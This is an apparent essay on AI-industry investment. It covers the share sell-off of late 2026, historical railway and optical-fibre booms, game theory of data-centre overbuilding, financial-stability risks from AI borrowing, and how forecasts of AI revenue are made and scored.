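AI shares then fell sharply. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Buyers at the October peak have lost money so far. Prices could have fallen because investors now expect less cash from the companies, want a higher return, or no longer expect to resell at a higher price, and only the third reason would mean that a bubble is ending, as sceptics predicted.

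Lower expected cash flows can explain much of a fall in share price. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October after search growth came in three percentage points below forecasts. If that shortfall lasted five years, search revenue would end up about 12% lower than investors had expected. A 13% fall is not absurd, though it is somewhat large given that search is only part of Alphabet and its cloud business was growing faster than ever. Investors may have concluded that AI would hurt search for longer than five years, and they may also have been paying too much before. The size of the fall fits both explanations.

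The fall in chip shares is harder to explain by bad news about present business, because Nvidia reported during the fall that its revenue had doubled in a year. A higher cost of capital could be responsible, since interest rates were rising. The data-centre company in the earlier example was worth $655 billion at a 9% cost of capital, and a rise to about 10.4% removes a quarter of that value even if expected cash does not change. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were also worried about things that would reduce chip sales later, including the financing of data centres and political opposition to building them.

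The chip companies' prices could still have included a bubble, because bad news and rising interest rates might also persuade speculators to sell. To separate the explanations, an analyst would need to know how much forecasts of long-run profit and the returns investors demanded had changed between October and December, and whether those changes were large enough to explain the fall. Any unexplained drop would be evidence of a bubble, but only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, which is Fama's problem again.

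Anthropic's shares climbed far above their listing price, while the Nasdaq stayed well below its October peak. Wang and Chen had considered model developers more vulnerable than chip companies, but prices moved the opposite way. These moves do not refute their view, because a price can rise further above fundamental value or fall below it.

The falls so far are also too small to count as a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition. The chip index would have to drop by another fifth from its end-November level to be 40% below its level at the start of October.

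## When a technology succeeds and its investors lose

AI could succeed as a technology even if AI shares crashed. Society, the companies that build AI infrastructure and their shareholders each earn a separate return, and some of these returns can be positive while others are negative. Society's return is what people gain from using the technology, minus the cost of building and running it. The builders' return is the cash their equipment earns, compared with what they spent on it. The shareholders' return also depends on the price they paid for their shares.

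Suppose several companies sell the same AI task. Each task costs $1 to run. The equipment to do one task a year costs its owner another $3 a year, which covers the purchase price and a 10% return. Customers would use 1 billion tasks a year if they were free, and 100 million fewer for each dollar added to the price. If the companies build equipment for 600 million tasks, they can sell them all at $4, which covers the full cost. If they build more, some equipment stands idle at that price. The owners of idle equipment gain from selling at any price above $1, because the money spent on the equipment is gone either way. Competition therefore pushes the price down until all the equipment is busy or the price reaches $1.

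In the table, the users' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

| Capacity, millions of tasks a year | Price | Users' gain, millions of dollars a year | Builders' gain or loss | Society's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $4.00 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 750 | $2.50 | 2,813 | −1,125 | 1,688 |
| 900 | $1.00 | 4,050 | −2,700 | 1,350 |
| 1,500 | $1.00 | 4,050 | −4,500 | −450 |

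With capacity for 900 million tasks, users gain more than twice as much as with 600 million, and the builders recover none of their spending on equipment. Society is still better off than it would be without the technology. But compared with 600 million, users gain an extra $2,250 million a year while the builders lose an extra $2,700 million, so the overbuilding wastes $450 million a year. At 1,500 million, much of the equipment never runs, and society as a whole loses too.

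A shareholder's return can differ from the builder's because it depends on the price paid for the shares. A network that cost $100 to build and earns $10 a year indefinitely gives its builder 10%, but someone who pays $300 for its shares gets only 3.3%. If the network earns just $4 a year, the builder gets 4%, but an investor who buys it out of bankruptcy for $30 gets 13%. Cisco, which sold networking equipment for the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at $500 billion (Goswami, 2026, *The AI Investment Cycle*). The internet succeeded and Cisco's profits grew, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until late 2025. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that even if AI succeeds, some companies with high valuations today may not be among the winners, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and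 lending*.

### Railways and optical fibre

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger relative to the economy than the AI boom is. Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts railway investment at £44 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP. The four hyperscalers' capital spending this year equals about 2.4% of American GDP, even including what they spend abroad. The first four rows of the table are Odlyzko's figures.

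| British railways | 1844 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,148 | 6,621 | 10,433 |
| Total capital invested, millions of pounds | 77.5 | 245.8 | 348.1 |
| Yearly revenue, millions of pounds | 5.0 | 12.7 | 26.4 |
| Yearly revenue per mile, pounds | 2,328 | 1,918 | 2,530 |
| Yearly revenue per £100 of capital | £6.50 | £5.20 | £7.60 |

Between 1844 and 1860, railway revenue from passengers more than tripled and revenue from goods rose almost ninefold. Yet *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Many people blamed fraud, above all by the railway magnate George Hudson, but Odlyzko thinks the main cause was bad forecasting. Promoters told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, as investors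 expected, the return would be 6% a year. The lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and took in £1,000 to £1,500, and running costs took about half of that. At the midpoints, the return was 1.8%. Goswami puts average dividends at about 2%.

Waiting helped railway investors only a little. By 1860 revenue per mile had passed its 1844 level, but if running costs still took half of revenue, the railways were earning under 4% on their capital. In 1855 *The Economist* had called the railways an honour to the age but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

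Much of the damage came from established, profitable railways that all expanded at once, often into places with less traffic. The hyperscalers are also all expanding at once. Railway revenue per mile fell 18% between 1844 and 1850. The equivalent for AI would be a fall in rent per chip as capacity grows. That has not happened yet, as H100 rents have risen over the past year. The assets differ most in how long they last. Trains ran on the track for generations, whereas AI chips probably earn money for five or six years.

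*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The network grew almost tenfold between 1833 and 1843. Building it cost about £75 million, 50% more than the companies had planned. Shares slumped in 1837, and in late 1841 one railway newspaper admitted that almost any other investment would have done better. Dividends then rose, and investors concluded that the slump had been a mistake.

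Railway investors in the 1830s were protected because their lines connected the largest cities, where traffic was heaviest, and because promoters had projected returns of 10% to 15%, against about 7% in the 1840s. If a line costs 50% more than planned, a projected 12% return falls to 8%, and a projected 7% return falls below 5%. The success of the 1830s also made later investors careless, and when shares fell in the late 1840s, they kept building because they remembered that the earlier sceptics had been wrong.

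Optimists about AI sometimes make the same argument, that earlier warnings proved wrong. But the H100 that repaid its price in about seventeen months did so during a shortage, and chips that companies install in 2027 may earn less, just as the railway lines of the 1840s earned less than the first ones.

American telecoms companies laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre in the 1990s boom, by Goswami's figures. Odlyzko puts the cost of the long-distance networks alone at around $100 billion. Most of the fibre had no customers. If only a tenth of a network is in use, each strand in use has to earn back the cost of ten, while rivals with idle strands will accept almost any price. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt. By 2003 capacity was so cheap that new companies could build businesses on moving large amounts of data.

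Goswami thinks OpenAI and Anthropic resemble these telecoms companies, because both labs depended on outside money and fast revenue growth. The comparison now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which can pay for its computing from revenue and holds a large cash reserve. It fits the neoclouds better still, because they borrow to build. The comparison with fibre is poor when it comes to usage, because less than 1% of rentable space in northern Virginia, the largest American data-centre market, was empty in 2024. Goswami does note that ordinary companies often use their own AI chips less than half the time. Fibre could also sit unused for ten years and still find customers, which a chip cannot do.

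Suppliers have sometimes done better than the companies they supplied. Andrew Carnegie made his fortune selling steel to American railways, many of which later went bankrupt, and Goswami compares Nvidia to him. Nvidia is more exposed than the comparison implies, because it has invested in some of its customers and would lose part of that money if they failed.

### Why companies may overbuild knowingly

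A company can be better off losing money on a data centre than not building it. Cahn's essay for Sequoia Capital, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, begins by imagining someone who controls the world's only AI company and knows that AI will matter as much as the internet. That person would still build slowly, waiting for some revenue, learning which cooling systems worked, and putting power plants in the right places. Cahn concludes that the argument over capital spending is about how fast to build, and that competition sets the pace.

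Microsoft, Amazon and Google each have a large cloud business to protect. When one spends more, the others have a reason to follow, especially since a rival may take scarce land, power and workers first. Suppose a cloud company expects to spend $200 billion on data centres that will earn back only $150 billion in today's money. It also expects to lose a tenth of its $1 trillion cloud business to rivals if it does not build. Building loses $50 billion and holding back loses $100 billion, so the managers should build, even though shareholders end up poorer than if the race had never begun.

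Goswami describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. In the table, higher numbers are better outcomes, and the first number in each pair is your company's.

| | Rival builds heavily | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build heavily | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| You hold back | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If your rival builds, you get 2 by building and 1 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you get 4 by building and 3 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the same is true for your rival, so you both build and get 2 each. You would both prefer to hold back and get 3, but neither can trust the other to do so, and competition law generally forbids companies to agree to limit capacity. This would explain why executives can say the industry is overspending and still spend more themselves.

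Goswami admits that real choices are more complicated, because a rival's lead in talent and supplies can make it more expensive to catch up. Building would also be worth less if extra computing improved models less and less.

The result depends heavily on the value of 1 assigned to a company that holds back while its rival builds. That value is low because of the assumption that a latecomer cannot catch up. If it were 2.5 instead, a company would do better to wait when its rival builds. One company would then build while the other waited, and the industry would overbuild less.

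The premise looks weak for model developers. Goswami reports that open-weight models trail the leaders by only about six months, and leading models on OpenRouter lose half their share of revenue within twelve weeks. A developer that falls behind can plausibly catch up if it still has money and staff. The premise is stronger for cloud companies, because suitable sites with power are scarce and customers sign multi-year contracts.

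However, a latecomer is shut out only while capacity is scarce, and overbuilding makes it plentiful. A company that expects a glut can plan to rent or buy capacity cheaply from owners in financial trouble. The fear of being late is therefore a good reason to secure power and customers during a shortage, but a much weaker reason to keep building after it ends.

Companies also justify overbuilding by saying that they can put spare capacity to other uses, which is partly true. A data centre can take new tenants or different work. A cluster too small or too old to train a leading model can still run models that answer customers' questions, and Meta or Google can use it to improve advertising. Some assets are much less flexible. Goswami points out that a gas plant built, or a nuclear reactor restarted, to supply one site takes years to plan, and its owner cannot easily move or resize it if the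 data centre does not need the power.

Even flexible equipment may not recover its cost, because a glut would leave many companies looking for new uses at once. In the earlier example, the equipment is fully used at a capacity of 900 million tasks and still earns nothing towards its purchase price. Flexible equipment protects a company best if the company's own products need the spare capacity.

Cahn argues in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* that the large technology companies are currently taking on much of this risk for the rest of the industry. Chip makers are paid when they deliver, and start-ups can rent computing without building anything. Cahn's earlier essay calls the spending in effect a subsidy for start-ups, since competition between cloud companies should lower the prices start-ups pay.

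### Perez and the productive bubble

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez explains why investors' losses might be part of how a technology spreads. She argues that each major technology goes through two periods. During installation, investors rush to fund new networks and companies, and share prices stop reflecting what the businesses earn. This usually ends in a crash. During deployment, companies throughout the economy learn to use the cheap infrastructure that is left, and most of the benefits arrive.

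Goswami calls the AI boom a productive bubble, meaning that its infrastructure is likely to outlast many of the companies that paid for it. On this view, AI is already capable enough to be widely useful, and how soon it pays off depends on how fast organisations adopt it. American factories took roughly thirty years to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Whether a bubble is productive depends on what would have happened without it. A bubble looks wasteful compared with building the right amount, which benefits society most in the earlier table, but Perez's defenders can reply that the realistic alternative is too little building. Francis Whishaw, a British railway engineer, wrote in 1840 that he had often heard people say that less than a tenth of the network would have been built if cost estimates had been honest. The defenders' argument is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, which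 needed investors willing to fund years of losses, than for the hyperscalers, which had enough cash to build a good deal anyway.

Some bubbles may not have been productive. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), the economist Tim Harford cites Odlyzko's view that Britain's third railway boom, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors, and that it is debatable whether the public gained more than they lost. In the 1830s, promoters had already proposed as many as four rival lines between the same places. A second line on a route that needs only one is like the idle equipment in the last row of the table.

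The strongest objection to applying the idea to AI is that chips don't last as long as railway track or fibre. Suppose again that 65% of this year's $750 billion of capital spending buys equipment that lasts five years, and the rest buys buildings that last twenty. If a crash came and demand returned only after ten years, the equipment would be worn out or obsolete, and the buildings would have half their lives left. About $131 billion, or 17% of the original spending, would remain. A fibre network with a twenty-year life would still have half its value, and a railway would have more.

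This may be somewhat too pessimistic. Chips become obsolete partly because companies keep buying better ones, and a crash would slow that buying. Owners might then run old chips for as long as nine years, as Google did with its P100s. Companies would also keep their power connections, trained staff and software, and anyone could still copy open-weight models for free. All of this would be useful, but less valuable than a national rail network.

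Short-lived assets have one advantage for the surviving companies, which is that surplus capacity wears out sooner. Suppose the industry has 50% more capacity than customers need and stops buying. If the capacity lasts five years and was added evenly over five years, the surplus would be gone in about twenty months. If it lasts twenty years and was added evenly over twenty, that would take almost seven years. Prices would therefore stay near running cost for less time than they did for fibre, so users would get less of a bargain and builders might recover sooner.

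### How losses could spread

How far investors' losses spread depends on whether the money came from shareholders or lenders. In Britain in the 1840s, Parliament limited how much railways could borrow. Ordinary shareholders suffered badly, but lenders were mostly repaid and few railways went bankrupt. American railways borrowed much more. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke and Company could not sell its bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway and stopped paying its creditors. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for the first time, and a long depression followed.

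AI companies are moving from the British pattern towards the American one as they borrow more. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial*, 2026). The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, more than five years of the four hyperscalers' operating cash flow at the third quarter's rate. Some of these commitments are less urgent than debt because they fall due only on delivery.

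Central banks worry more about how investors will respond to losses than about the losses themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that hedge funds had borrowed much more to buy shares and that many held similar positions. Suppose a fund owns $100 of AI shares, bought with $60 of borrowed money and $40 of its own. If the shares fall by a quarter, as chip shares did in October and November, the fund has $75 of shares and $15 of its own money. It now owns $5 of shares for each dollar of its own, up from $2.50. To return to the old ratio, it must sell half its shares, which pushes prices down further.

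A fund that cannot sell AI shares at a reasonable price may sell government bonds instead. The Bank of England sees this as one way that losses on AI shares could raise governments' borrowing costs. The November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that several weaknesses could now cause trouble at the same time.

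With circular financing, one company's failure can cause several losses at once. In the blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. The deals included about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a company that received this money got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, its investors' shares would lose value, and its debt would become riskier. Wu called this kind of risk a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

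AI investment could also affect the wider economy through interest rates, even without a crash. The Bank of England thinks demand for money to build data centres may be helping to push up real interest rates worldwide. Critics made a similar complaint about the railways during Britain's financial crisis of 1847. Higher rates raise borrowing costs for governments and households and lower the value of AI shares. Bailey also listed late profits as a risk, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

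The financial system has coped so far. Companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, and the Bank found little effect on other markets. A default by a large borrower would be a harder test than these share losses. The IMF officials report that in a severe shock, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their capital requirements, up from 18% a year ago. This estimate measures how fragile banks are, not how likely AI is to cause such a shock.

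Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including rules requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to those industries and to avoid lending too much to any one of them. Such rules would make banks safer but would not directly limit what technology companies promise one another or what hedge funds borrow elsewhere.

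## How forecasts of the timing are made and scored

Predictions that AI investors will profit or lose money often leave out the date. A testable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a probability or range, and a source that will settle the answer. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026?* comes close. It defines the quantity as December's advertising revenue multiplied by twelve, and gives a median of about $1.8 billion, with a 50% chance that the answer lies between $1.4 billion and $2.38 billion. Its weakness is the source, because OpenAI publishes no full accounts and the answer may depend on a leak.

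A stated probability lets other people score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both hit their revenue goals for the year. Lee scores 0.04 if both do and 0.64 if either misses. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

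"AI is a bubble" has no quantity, date, probability or source. The table turns it into three questions, where a yes supports the sceptics.

| What the sceptic means | Question | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares will collapse | Will the PHLX chip index close at least 40% below its October 2026 peak by the end of October 2028? | Published closing prices |
| Customers will pay too little | Will generative AI revenue outside China be under $400 billion in 2028? | Exponential View's count |
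| The equipment will not earn back its cost | Will the four hyperscalers report over $75 billion of write-downs on servers and data centres for 2026 to 2028? | Annual reports |

Greenwood and colleagues define a crash as a 40% fall. Customers must pay about $400 billion a year to cover the 2026 equipment alone, and $75 billion is a tenth of that equipment's cost. The answers can differ. For example, if the chip index crashed while revenue passed $400 billion and write-downs stayed small, the shares would have been too expensive but the data centres a reasonable investment.

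### Extending trends, adding up customers and asking panels

The simplest method is to extrapolate past growth. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each developer's revenue run rate, 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic, and calculated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion. Its 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027. You and Bye's figures put the two companies about level at the end of March, with a combined run rate of some $55 billion. The interval contained the right date, but the central estimate was about five months late, and each company's run rate was under $30 billion when they drew level. Epoch AI had warned that its interval reflected only noise in the data, not everything that might change.

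A trend forecast depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes. You and Bye put the two developers' combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026. By the end of 2027 it would be about $450 billion if it tripled every year, $265 billion if it doubled, and $180 billion if it grew by half. If it kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, which You and Bye call unreasonable as a forecast. They suggest that growth comes in stacked waves. ChatGPT brought OpenAI more than tenfold growth in 2023, which slowed to threefold in 2024, and coding agents then set off another wave. A line fitted to past revenue cannot show when a wave will end or whether another will follow.

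A forecaster who builds up from users and prices has to say who will pay. If 100 million office workers have access to an AI tool, 30% of them pay and each spends $50 a month, revenue is $18 billion a year. But errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the three could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, revenue could be anywhere from $5 billion to $61 billion. The method also misses kinds of use that do not exist yet. A forecaster who counted $20 subscriptions in early 2025 would have left out the programmers who now spend many times that on coding agents.

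Scenarios handle such surprises better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to industry revenue of $300 billion in 2028, 50% to $600 billion and 25% to $1.5 trillion. The weighted average, $750 billion, is the right input for a share price, but ordering computing to match it is dangerous because there is a 75% chance that the order would be too large. Amodei plans for a bad case instead. The Decoder reported that Anthropic tries to buy only as much computing as it could pay for in its 10th-percentile scenario. However, the probabilities are guesses, and nobody can check them from one outcome.

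Panels average the guesses of many people, which cancels individual errors but not shared ones. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. These markets absorb news quickly. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move in early August 2025, a few days before the release. Prices are less reliable for events several years away, because traders could earn interest elsewhere. At 5% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only 78 cents today, which looks like a 78% chance unless the market pays interest on deposits.

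### Real interest rates as a signal

Ordinary financial markets also contain forecasts, but share prices are a poor guide to them. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that rapid growth would raise future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, and that fear of an AI catastrophe would lower share prices. They proposed watching real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation, instead.

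Their argument starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect humanity to be extinct have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders become scarcer and real interest rates rise. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

r = ρ + γg + d

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and d is the yearly probability of extinction. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth is 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate is 31%.

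Chow and colleagues supported the theory with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain few independent cases. Survey data on expected inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

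A low interest rate is weaker evidence against explosive growth than this suggests. Suppose investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in ten years and stay there. On the assumptions above, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be about 21.7%. If they see only a 10% chance of the jump, the yield is about 3.35%, compared with 3% if they see no chance. The bond is nearly worthless if growth explodes, so a 10% chance of that cuts its price by about 10%, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield over 30 years. Even a 50% chance raises the yield to only 5.3%. Low long-term yields are therefore evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is nearly certain, but they cannot be used to tell a 10% chance from none.

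Real yields have risen since the paper came out. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the American 30-year real yield at about 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. That could be the signal Chow and colleagues described, but Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) lists calmer inflation expectations, AI companies' demand for capital, and government deficits as other causes. AI companies' borrowing raises rates whether or not anyone expects to be richer. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). On that estimate, expected productivity gains from AI would explain about a seventh of the rise.

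The economist Robin Brooks thinks even that is too much. In August, he used data on national saving and investment to argue in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that the budget deficit was the main cause of higher yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he used the fall in AI shares in early November as a test. If AI had been holding up the yield on ten-year loans that start in ten years, that yield should have fallen that week, but it did not. The test is useful but narrow, because investors were worried about rules and permits for data centres, which could hurt chip makers without changing anyone's view of growth in the late 2030s.

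Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, ran a more systematic test by measuring American bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner. With γ at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other possible explanations, such as AI gains going to rich households that save most of them, or making government debt look safer.

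Björkegren had extended a 2025 version of this test to 47 releases, including open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. He also found that the original estimates, added together, implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when yields averaged about 4.25%. If investors were responding to AI progress itself, it should matter less whether a model is open or closed. The tests are better evidence that yields move around model releases than of what investors expect.

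Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods, such as treatments for diseases that are now incurable, people may want to save more to buy them, and rates need not rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people competing for wealth before AI arrives and finds that this competition raises interest rates.

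Interest rates are also a limited signal for investors in AI companies, because they could stay normal even if AI spending pays off. Industry revenue of $2 trillion a year would require far less than 30% growth in the whole economy.

### Forecasts that have come due

The best-documented forecasts are of the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in December 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) drew nine forecasters in February 2025, with a median of $18.2 billion and a middle half of $13.8 to $26.2 billion, all below the outcome.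 An earlier version of the Metaculus question (2024) stayed open all year and shows an estimate of $29.8 billion. That estimate is much closer, but it is weak evidence of foresight because forecasters could revise it as the companies' revenue became known.

Epoch AI found two causes for the survey's miss. The question gave a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. The median answer was 3.4 times the outdated starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains nearly half of the miss (in proportional terms) and the low growth assumption explains the rest. Respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected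 AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and their median forecasts of several benchmark scores were close.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in that survey even though she forecast only $17 billion. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had thought the question asked for revenue over the whole of 2025, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. But she had probably got her figure by multiplying the run rate given in the survey, so the misreading did not excuse the error.

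Forecasts for 2026 have also been low so far. The Verge reported that more than 300 people surveyed at an AI conference gave a median guess of $30 billion for OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) projected revenue for the year of nearly $40 billion for OpenAI, which looks about right, and $15 to $20 billion for Anthropic, which passed that range early in the third quarter.

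Amodei's own forecast shows why it matters whether a forecast refers to revenue earned or to a run rate. In late 2025 he said that Anthropic's revenue in 2026 could be between $20 billion and $50 billion, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, a summary of the interview. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion by the end of September and is on course for just over $50 billion for the year. But Amodei had described 2025 as a year of $8 to $10 billion, and Anthropic earned only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so he must have meant run rates. If his range for 2026 was also a run rate, the third-quarter run rate of $68 billion was already more than a third above the top of it. He was too cautious on either measure, and this cost Anthropic money, because it later bought $5 billion of computing at high short-term prices.

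| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast, billions of dollars | Outcome, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Three developers' run rate, December 2025 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Cotra | Same | 17 | 30.5 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | Same | 18.2 | 30.4 |
| Conference survey | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | 30 | About 50 by September |
| SiliconANGLE | Anthropic's revenue, 2026 | 15–20 | 33.2 by September |
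| Amodei | Anthropic's revenue, 2026 | 20–50 | 33.2 by September |

The six misses in the table are not independent, because most of these forecasters assumed that growth would slow and were wrong for the same reason, the arrival of coding agents. Other forecasts have since been too high. Investors had expected OpenAI's run rate to reach nearly $70 billion by the end of September, about $20 billion more than it did. A forecaster who raises every estimate simply because past ones were low would repeat that mistake.

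Spending forecasts were also low. Lee expected big technology companies' capital spending to exceed $500 billion in 2026, and the four hyperscalers alone now plan $720 to $740 billion.

Cahn's predictions for 2026 have had mixed results. In *AI in 2026*, he predicted fast adoption and delays to both data centres and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said one sign of data-centre delays would be hyperscalers storing chips instead of installing them. Amazon did take delivery of billions of dollars of racks before final installation, although it calls this routine, and late capacity made Microsoft cut its spending plan. Cahn deserves credit for predicting delays, though his claim that "many" data centres would fall behind is too vague to score exactly. He was clearly right about adoption.

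Cahn's prediction about AGI has done worst. He expected the view that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s to spread beyond Silicon Valley. In February, Amodei told Patel he still had a hunch that AI equal to a country of geniuses would arrive in 2026 or 2027. In July, Cahn wrote that spending had sped up again in 2026 because AI agents could work on longer tasks.

Dated predictions of a crash are rare. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, came close in June 2024, when he said that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in December 2025 with spending still rising, but coding had become an important use by then, so his warning was never tested. People who warned of a crash without giving a date cannot fairly claim this autumn's falls as a success, because share prices were bound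 to fall at some point.

Scoring would also discourage forecasters from always giving a high chance of a crash. American industries crashed in 14% of two-year periods in Greenwood and colleagues' data. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of a crash scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who always gives 14% scores 0.02 when there is no crash and 0.74 when there is, which averages out to a lower, and therefore better, score over many ordinary periods. To beat a constant 14% forecast, a sceptic has to raise the probability at the right times.

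### Forecasts still open

Some forecasts will come due within weeks. Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 60% chance of it being between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $118 billion by the end of September, so the outcome will probably be above her median and well inside her range. xAI's figure may be hard to find now that the company is part of SpaceX. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the AI Digest survey, which also covers revenue and closed in January.

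Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) covers 2027. The estimated probability was 82.5% with two forecasters and 55% with 79. Anthropic would reach $100 billion if its revenue grew by about 11% a quarter from the third quarter of 2026. Growth was 47% in the most recent quarter, but 赵's estimates for August and September imply only 11% to 21% a quarter. A yes therefore looks somewhat more likely than 55%, though a further slowdown could prevent it.

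In his boldest forecast, Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest path he thought plausible, revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and in the trillions by 2030. If he meant the whole industry, revenue is already close to the 2028 level, with a run rate of around $200 billion.

The next table shows what this and other open forecasts imply for 2027 and 2028, assuming constant percentage growth. Anthropic's target is its own forecast of $190 to $200 billion for 2028. OpenAI's is $125 billion for 2029, from figures that leaked in 2025 and were recorded by All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks a podcast's predictions. Bain's is the middle of its range for the uses it can already identify. The first two rows show year-end run rates, and the last two show revenue earned during the year.

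| Forecast | Starting point, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: industry reaches $2 trillion by the end of 2029 | $200 billion | $430 billion | $930 billion |
| Bain: industry reaches $1.5 trillion in 2031 | $200 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion |
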